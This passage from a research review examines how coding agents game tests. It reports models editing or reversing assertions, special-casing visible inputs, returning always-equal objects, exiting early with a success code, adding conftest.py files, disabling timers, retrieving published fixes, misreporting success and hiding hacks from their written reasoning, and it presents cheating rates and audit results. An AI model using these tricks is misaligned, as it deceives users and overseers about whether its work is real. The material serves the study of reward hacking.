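The overall figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder are close partly because the predictor's errors cancel out. It underrates their Go tests and overrates their Java tests. It also rates Gemini's tests as highly as Qwen3-Coder's overall, although nearly four times as many of Qwen3-Coder's are useful.

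Such errors matter more if the predictions become a reward, because the trainer then rewards individual tests rather than averages. The predictor approved 14% of Gemini's Java tests, but only about 1% of all those tests were useful, so at least nine in ten of its approvals were wrong. It had particular trouble noticing missing dependencies and duplicated definitions. A model could therefore earn a reward for a plausible test that doesn't compile. Bruches and colleagues have not yet used the predictor in reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how quickly a model would learn to write such tests.

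## How coding agents game the tests that judge them

A coding agent earns reward by passing tests that someone else wrote. Long before language models could write software, simpler tools that searched for passing code produced some that passed the tests without fixing anything.

### Repairs that deleted the problem

In 2009, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by imitating evolution. It makes many copies of a program and edits each at random, for instance by deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the code. It keeps the copies that pass the most tests and edits them again, until one passes them all. The number of tests passed acts as a reward, although GenProg doesn't use reinforcement learning.

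*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two of GenProg's results. In one, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. The winning patch made the program return an empty list, which is always in order. In the other, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. The patch deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the comparison found no difference.

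GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches in 2015 and found correct ones for only two bugs. For some programs, the test scripts had checked only the exit code, which shows whether a program finished normally, and not the program's output. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. The researchers then built Kali, which can only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

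Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* They had repair tools patch student programs using one test suite, then ran the patched programs on a second. Many patches that passed every test in the first suite failed tests in the second, and some broke behaviour that had worked before the repair.

### What agents exploit

GenProg found its shortcuts by blind search. A language model can read the tests and the scripts that run them, so it can look for shortcuts directly. Different shortcuts exploit different parts of the evaluation.

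In special-casing, the code recognises an input from the visible tests and returns the expected answer, as the leap-year lookup table does. Code that counts its calls and changes its answer on the second one also depends on the visible tests, because the agent has to know the order in which they run.

An agent can also change the tests themselves by weakening an assertion, marking a test to be skipped or replacing a stored expected output. In one of the impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues built, a test wrongly required two references to the same class to differ. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had been told not to modify the tests, reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining why. The model was right about the test, but it broke the rule instead of reporting the error.

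Other shortcuts exploit the program that runs the tests. An agent may change the settings that decide which tests run or how long each may take. It can also interfere with the comparison between actual and expected results without editing the tests or these settings. When one test required the same value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that compares as equal to any string.

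The remaining shortcuts use knowledge of the evaluation. Many coding tasks come from real bugs in public projects, so the accepted fix is available online. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an agent working on a tool for managing cloud services that recognised which published change had fixed its bug and requested the code of that change. Another agent searched GitHub for the exact title of its task. The resulting patch may be correct, so testing the code cannot expose this shortcut. Rewarding it still defeats the purpose of the training, because the model practises searching instead of debugging.

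The Qwen Team counted such behaviours while training one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, on tasks made from GitHub changes. An automated reviewer read the record of each attempt and labelled it. One attempt can have several labels:

| What the agent exploits | Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible inputs | Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
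| Tests and expected values | Changing tests or stored outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Program that runs the tests | Changing its settings or surroundings | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Knowledge of the evaluation | Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Knowledge of the evaluation | Reasoning about hidden tests or the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Knowledge of the evaluation | Looking up information about the fix online | 7.03% | 61.69% |
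| Knowledge of the evaluation | Retrieving the fix itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| | All attempts | | 59.99% |

The Qwen Team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", which is more accurate than calling them all gaming, because programmers routinely look through a project's history and search for error messages.

Only the two kinds of online search are associated with an above-average pass rate. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, and it concludes that these precautions reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts. Low pass rates are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be correct, because agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and honest attempts pass 80% of the time on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. Tampering raises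 the pass rate on hard tasks to 40%, and agents do it in half of their attempts at those tasks. The overall pass rate is then 55%, so attempts that involve tampering pass less often than average even though tampering doubles their chance of success.

A behaviour can also receive a lot of reward without raising the pass rate. About 15.5% of all attempts fitted the code to visible tests and passed, roughly a quarter of all passing attempts. Training on pass or fail alone reinforces all of these test-fitting attempts.

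The Qwen Team also used three benchmarks from the SWE-Bench family, in which agents repair real bugs in public projects, to measure shortcuts after reinforcement learning. This time, a monitor flagged suspicious access to information. On SWE-Bench Verified, Qwen-Turbo passed 77.8% of tasks, but the monitor flagged more than half of those passes. Across all three benchmarks, it flagged about 42% of passes. During training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of unflagged passes fell sharply.

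When the Qwen Team used a monitor to penalise flagged behaviour during training, attempts that passed but were flagged fell from an average of 28.57% of all attempts to 0.56%, and attempts that passed without being flagged rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same kind of monitor was used for both the penalty and the measurement, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise.

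### Visible tests minus held-out tests

Reading the record of every attempt is expensive, and it requires somebody to decide what counts as a shortcut. SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that produced the 2,900-line table posing as a C compiler, needs only two test suites. Its measure is the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of a suite's tests that the program passes.

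In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent must build a whole program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. Zhao and colleagues maintain that the held-out tests add no requirements, since the specification already says that users will combine the features.

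The experiments covered OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source tool, with several models from Chinese developers. An outer program ran each agent repeatedly and decided which version to develop further. Nearly every combination came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Scores on the held-out tests were much lower, and for Claude Code the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on the outer program.

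The gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Letting agents work longer didn't close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened. More demanding visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points. The database has only 11 held-out tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests.

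### Whether the gap measures gaming

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap" and write that a gap above zero reflects an agent gaming the proxy. The leap-year function shows why this claims too much. Suppose the visible tests are the usual four (2024 true, 2023 false, 1900 false and 2000 true) and the held-out tests are 2028 true, 2100 false, 2200 false and 2400 true:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
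|---|---|---|---|
| The correct function | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| The same, with 200 in place of 400 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 25 points |
| Lookup table of the visible tests | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50 points |
| `return False` | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

A program with an honest mistake has half the gap of the lookup table, and a useless program has no gap at all. Likewise, in SpecBench, the C compilers with a gap of zero didn't work.

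In an experiment reported in the appendix, Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nobody had developed this compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming them can't explain the gap. Nearly all of it came from held-out tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The compiler accepted many of these programs, including one that defines the same variable twice.

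Zhao and colleagues treat the compiler's failure to reject invalid programs as reward hacking against its original test suite, which contained only valid programs. It could equally be an unfinished feature that went unnoticed because no test covered it. The failure also complicates their claim that the held-out tests only combine features that the visible tests check individually, because rejecting invalid programs is a separate feature.

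The generated programs fell into four groups: genuine solutions, programs whose features don't work together, programs that miss unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. The link between the gap and task size is good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs more than that of small ones. It is much weaker evidence that agents cheat more on large tasks, because deliberate exploits were rare and a large program has more places to be incomplete.

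### Tests that contradict the task

ImpossibleBench uses tests that no honest solution can pass, so honest but incomplete solutions aren't mistaken for gaming. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Each task has one version in which a single expected result is changed and another in which two tests contradict each other. For SWE-bench, they kept an altered test only if both the accepted repair and the unrepaired code failed it.

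Agents could read and edit the test files, and had several chances to submit, with a report on which tests had failed. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result, these were the pass rates, all of which count as cheating:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. The models' methods varied more than their cheating rates. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, made their code record earlier calls and changed how it tested equality. GPT-5 and o3 used each of these three methods in more than 14% of their successful cheats.

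Some of these passes may not be gaming. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to stop Django, a framework for building websites, from using two outdated option names when it connects to a database. The altered test expected an outdated name to take priority over the new one. Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and justified this as backward compatibility. The code contradicts the task, but a programmer might read the test as a hint about what the maintainers wanted. This explanation is less plausible when two tests contradict each other, because no interpretation of the task can satisfy both.

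Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, whereas Thaman found that models took more shortcuts on harder jobs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because agents can't pass the impossible versions honestly, so the original difficulty affects only how hard it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may need longer to understand a complicated project before they can cheat in it.

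### Instructions, test access and a way to stop

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often agents cheated on LiveCodeBench. Zhong and colleagues used the version with contradictory tests and tried four sets of instructions, all of which forbade modifying the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so an agent that cheated was still obeying part of its instructions. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions asked them only to follow the specification. The strictest version told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape its code to pass. Under that version, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

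The same change reduced cheating much less on the SWE-bench tasks. With strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests, compared with 66% under looser instructions. For Opus 4.1, the figures were 50% and 55%.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them. This worked particularly well for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing, but it can't prevent special-casing. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed ones, raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on the original tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

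Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a phrase they could submit to end the task and call for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. The agents had already been told to stop if they found a flawed test, so for the OpenAI models, having a definite way to stop mattered more than being allowed to. When agents had no such phrase, the outer program kept returning the failed submission and asking for another.

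### METR's measurements of frontier models

Zhong and colleagues altered their tests deliberately, but agents also game tests that nobody designed to catch cheating. METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, reported in June 2025 that o3 and other models had gamed its research-engineering tasks. For example, a model replaced the timing function, so the scorer recorded a false speed.

METR also varied the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

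| Added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approaches that the author of the task had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of five, which would fit 20 attempts per prompt. If so, a difference of ten percentage points is only two attempts, and the 95% figure does not prove that appealing to the designer's intentions backfires. None of the requests in the table came close to stopping the behaviour. They specify what the model should avoid, whereas the strict instructions in ImpossibleBench also specify what it should do instead, which may explain why those instructions worked better on short problems.

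Newer models continued to cheat. In a report on February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the tests in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, one of METR's hardest programming benchmarks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an agent that had to make a program run faster disabled the test's timer instead, much as models had done the year before.

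By June, gaming had made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. METR gives models over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer, and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

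The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly affect a model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, passing four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%, so the other two scoring methods put the horizon at longer tasks. METR has few long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of them.

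METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of the model's ability. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. The same method may also overrate the model if some cheating escaped detection. METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's account before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

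*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports what METR and Redwood Research found about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents developed a universal cheat for their test within four hours, then worked for days on tricking the scorer into accepting cheats.

### Copied fixes and everyday coding

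Benchmarks built from public projects are especially easy to game by looking up the answer. Rogero reports that in June 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. On the same benchmark, the Qwen Team's monitor had flagged about 38% of Qwen-Turbo's passes. The two figures come from different automated judges, so they don't show which model copies more, but both suggest that a pass on this benchmark is poor evidence of debugging skill.

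Blocking one source can lead agents to try another. Rogero notes that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub in earlier work, agents tried other commands to get around the block.

There is less evidence about ordinary use, where the agent works for a person instead of trying to earn a score. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of real coding sessions in August 2026. It looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and Rogero describes the rates of both as high. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. Exaggerating success misleads the user without changing any test, so these rates cover more than the gaming of tests.

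### Whether stronger models game more

Findings seem to conflict on whether more capable models game tests more. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Cursor's audit also found more gaming by more capable models, except among GPT models. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps.

Much of the conflict arises because skill has different effects in the two tests. In SpecBench, a more skilled agent can make the features of its program work together, which reduces the gap whether or not the agent is inclined to cheat. In ImpossibleBench, an honest solution cannot pass, so extra skill can raise the score only by helping the agent find a trick that works. Neither result shows how a stronger model behaves on an ordinary task, where it has a better chance of both passing honestly and finding a shortcut.

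The exceptions suggest that ability isn't the whole explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on evaluations of hacking skill, but in different ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems outside the test or searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions on their environment. The institute concluded that a model's training techniques substantially shape its cheating, along with its raw capability.

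## What training on faulty test suites does to a model

The tests used to reward a coding model during training can accept wrong code or reject correct code, and these two errors affect what the model learns in different ways.

### What each error teaches

Suppose a coder makes eight attempts at the leap-year function. Three are correct, three forget the rule for multiples of 400 (`y%4==0 and y%100!=0`), and two are `return False`. If an attempt earns 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, GRPO gives each attempt the following advantage:

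| Suite | Correct | No rule for 400 | `return False` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 true, 2023 false, 1900 false, 2000 true | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| The same without the test for 2000 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| The same, but expecting false for 2000 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| The first suite, plus a test for an error message that the task never mentions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the test for 2000 makes the suite leaky. Training then reinforces the correct function and the mistaken one equally, so it no longer corrects the mistake, though it doesn't favour it either. The leak favours wrong code only when no attempt in the group is correct, because the mistaken programs then receive all the positive advantage.

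A test with the wrong expected answer for 2000 does more damage, because it trains the coder away from the correct function. The coder usually learns nothing from the test for an unstated message, because every attempt fails. But if one correct attempt happens to include the message, that attempt gets +2.65 and the other correct attempts get −0.38. The coder then learns to guess requirements that the tests check but the task doesn't state.

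Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites a theoretical result by Rad and colleagues that covers both errors. Under this result, wrong answers disappear during training if the suite accepts a larger share of right programs than of wrong ones, and become more common if it accepts a smaller share. For the eight attempts, the share of right programs accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 without the test for 2000, and 0 − 3/5 = −0.6 when the suite expects false for 2000.

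These shares can change as the coder learns. Once training on the leaky suite has eliminated `return False`, the suite accepts every wrong program that remains, and the difference falls to 0. A leak can therefore preserve wrong code without making it more common. Random errors tend to average out, whereas a suite that lacks a test for 2000 accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which randomly flipping up to 15% of verdicts did little harm.

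### How often suites accept wrong code

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes an audit that uses language models in three roles. An attacker writes patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. A test writer then tries to catch such a patch with a new test, and a judge decides whether the test succeeds. The audit checks each role's work by running code and comparing it with the gold patch.

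The attacker worked on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It saw the bug report, the tests that the repair had to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and it proposed up to three patches per task. When a patch passed, another model wrote a script that ran both it and the gold patch on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the gold patch. The rate depended heavily on the attacker:

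| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One patch for Django configured encryption only for the exact file names in the test. Other patches were less clearly wrong, because two good repairs can behave differently on inputs that nobody specified. The last column is therefore the safer measure. Some supposed exploits were real repairs. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it except for details such as spacing. If a bug needs only a small repair, fixing it may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

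An attacker's success rate shows what a suite would accept but not what a training run has rewarded, so the audit examined 5,016 records of coding attempts that developers had used to fine-tune an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model would imitate. The audit excluded patches whose text matched the accepted repair, then ran one patch for each of 873 tasks and compared its behavior with the repair's. Of these patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the repair on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case the bug report described.

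The 19.4% is an upper bound on the share of wrong fixes. A model labelled 60 of those 169 patches wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Harmless differences included result order and output formatting. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the accepted repair did. The 60 wrong fixes make up 6.9% of the 873 patches, and a second model's labels give a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of them. The same method found that 5.4% of fixes were wrong in training data from R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks, and a stricter review found 2.3% in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

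The tests plainly shaped some of the wrong fixes. One skipped the exact path the test checked, and another detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Others could be ordinary oversights, such as a library that loaded only 400 of its 589 components.

The audit also found that 134 publicly submitted coding systems passed the hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. The hackable tasks may mainly be the ones that are easier to pass, which would explain most of the gap without leaks inflating scores. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 tasks in its first run, 28 of them hackable, and comparing all 32 with the remaining tasks gives nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. Combining three attacker runs left only modest evidence that the leaks had an extra effect.

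### How often suites reject right code

A developer who adds tests to block exploits can easily make the suite reject correct solutions. For 11 tasks with low quality scores, the audit had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests that should fail on known exploits, then ran each test on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a pass or fail result, 65 (61.9%) failed. The faults included a wrong import path and an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. Adding any of these 65 tests to the suite would have denied the gold patch its reward.

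The judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. Across four versions of the procedure, it decided 92 times that a test would block an exploit. Running the code could check 61 of those verdicts, and 30 of them were wrong. In 14 of the 30, the test failed on the gold patch, and in the other 16 it passed on both the gold patch and the exploit. When nobody ran the tests on the gold patch first, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but only one was. The samples are small, and a model from 2025 wrote the tests.

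Tests from real projects also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* gives the same figure for tasks that reject correct solutions.

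The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so faulty tasks were more likely to enter OpenAI's sample. The figure represents about 82 tasks. If all the unexamined tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading, and reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. The 30% therefore covers more than tasks that reject correct code, though vague tasks also do so when their tests accept only one of several reasonable interpretations.

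OpenAI's two audits covered benchmarks, not training sets, but developers often build both from public projects, so training sets probably contain similar faults. If so, tasks that reject every honest solution could reward gaming, as contradictory tests do. OpenAI did not train a model in either audit to test this.

### A controlled experiment with a leaky suite

An early version of the hackability audit identified a missing experiment that would train models on faulty and repaired tests with the same amount of computation. Zhang ran a version of it and registered the main analysis in advance, so that the results could not influence the choice of method.

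The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. In the leaky condition, a program earned a reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the hardened condition, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds. Zhang repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

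The main outcome was the pass rate on 292 held-out problems, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests. Zhang chose a margin of 1.5 percentage points and used a non-inferiority test to check whether leaky training was worse by at least that much. Passing the non-inferiority test doesn't show that the two kinds of training are equally good.

The hardened models finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The one-sided 95% upper bound on their lead was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. The leaky suite had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but Zhang found no comparable effect on held-out problems.

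The margin is large compared with the gains from training. Both conditions improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and the experiment can't rule out a loss of nearly that size. Zhang says that true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points can't be reliably detected with five seeds.

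Leaks can also do more damage on some problems than the average shows. On held-out problems where the original tests were leaky, the hardened Qwen models led by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 on the others. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference went the other way for the DeepSeek model.

### Why the leak did so little

Zhang's results fit the leap-year example, in which a leak mostly fails to correct mistakes the model already makes. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This check predicted well which problems would reward wrong programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). On problems it flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

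The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also examined 11 common error patterns that the leaky tests rewarded. For nine of them, the wrong outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' passing programs as among the trained models'. In about 12% of the groups of attempts where at least one program passed, all the passing programs failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only suspect code. Such groups didn't become more common during training.

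Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Many of the rest had run into faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The "hardened" suite therefore rejected some correct code, which may have narrowed the gap between the two conditions.

Four hundred steps might have been too few for gaming to develop, so Zhang ran new 800-step experiments with the DeepSeek and Llama models. The share of groups in which only suspect programs passed did not grow in either experiment. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against growth, but the Llama experiment could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

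### Where gaming grew during training

Other experiments did find that gaming grew, but most of them first showed the model a way to game. In *Countdown-Code*, models could solve arithmetic puzzles or tamper with the program that checked their answers. When at least 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained gaming, the behaviour reappeared during later reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

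Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming problems from CodeContests. Three tricks could defeat the tests:

- ending the test run early with an exit code that signals success
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything
- adding a `conftest.py` file, which changes how the testing tool pytest reports its results

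In one version, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt left the tricks out, but the models had trained on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned them, such as blog posts and research papers. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* used the same three tricks with four other models.

| Experiment | What the experimenters supplied | Change during reinforcement learning |
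|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Nothing about gaming | No growth in wrong programs that pass |
| *Countdown-Code* | Gaming in at least 1% of fine-tuning examples | Gaming resurfaced and grew |
| Golechha and colleagues, with prompts | A description of the tricks and a request not to use them | All four models learned to game the tests |
| Golechha and colleagues, with documents | Invented documents about the tricks | Both Olmo models learned to, neither GPT-OSS model did |
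| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* | Prompts or invented documents | All four models learned to game the tests |

The most likely explanation for the different results is that some exploits were easier for the models to find and reuse. A program that omits the 400 rule earns a reward only on the leap-year task, and only if the suite doesn't test 2000. But ending the test run early works on every task, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on all of them.

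Hints also make a trick turn up more often during training. If a model tries the trick once in 10,000 attempts, about 0.08% of groups of eight attempts will contain it. If documents or prompts raise that rate to once in 100, the share rises to 7.7%. Golechha and colleagues saw a small increase of this kind before reinforcement learning. Without a description in the prompt, models trained on the documents rarely gamed tests, while the original models never did.

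Honest attempts, which compete with gaming for reward, also succeeded at different rates. In Zhang's experiment, the models trained on the extra tests passed them in 36% to 50% of their attempts. Golechha and colleagues removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on its first try, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* also used hard problems. In its experiments with prompts, the pass rate under tests that blocked the three tricks stayed near zero. These experiments also differ in other ways, including model size, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

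Gaming can increase even without planted hints. The Qwen Team's model, for example, learned to exploit information about existing fixes. That shortcut was easy to find and worked on many tasks, which fits the same explanation.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what it has learned. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a judging model compared the reasoning and code of models trained on invented documents. The two Qwen models left the reward hack out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of confirmed cases, and the Llama and Gemma models did so in nearly all of theirs.

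### Whether gaming spreads to other conduct

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that models which learned to game coding tasks also behaved badly on unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody directly rewarded the other behaviour. According to Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic told a model about the tricks through prompts or invented documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training. Golechha and colleagues ran their experiments to test whether the result holds for open models and tools.

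They scored models on six evaluations. One of them, Frame Colleague, appears to test whether a model will shift blame onto a colleague, and Monitor Disruption whether it will interfere with oversight. These are the results after training on the documents, for the runs in which the model learned to game tests:

| Model and run | Average of six evaluations | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
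| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The average makes the misconduct look more widespread than it was. In the first run, the Frame Colleague evaluation accounts for most of the 12.8%, and the other five evaluations average about 2.4%. When the models learned about the tricks from prompts, the four highest averages ranged from 4.0% to 6.4%.

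Some of the misconduct may also have had other causes. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the tricks disabled. The 32B model's score rose significantly above that baseline, but the 7B model's increase was less clear because its baseline had also drifted towards misconduct. The documents alone raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect. Golechha and colleagues conclude that gaming was consistent but emergent misalignment was not.

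Anthropic also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that gaming is allowed. The company reported that this limited the effect of gaming on the model's other conduct, though the method doesn't aim to stop the gaming itself. The idea is that if a model games tests with permission, the reward doesn't also reinforce breaking rules.

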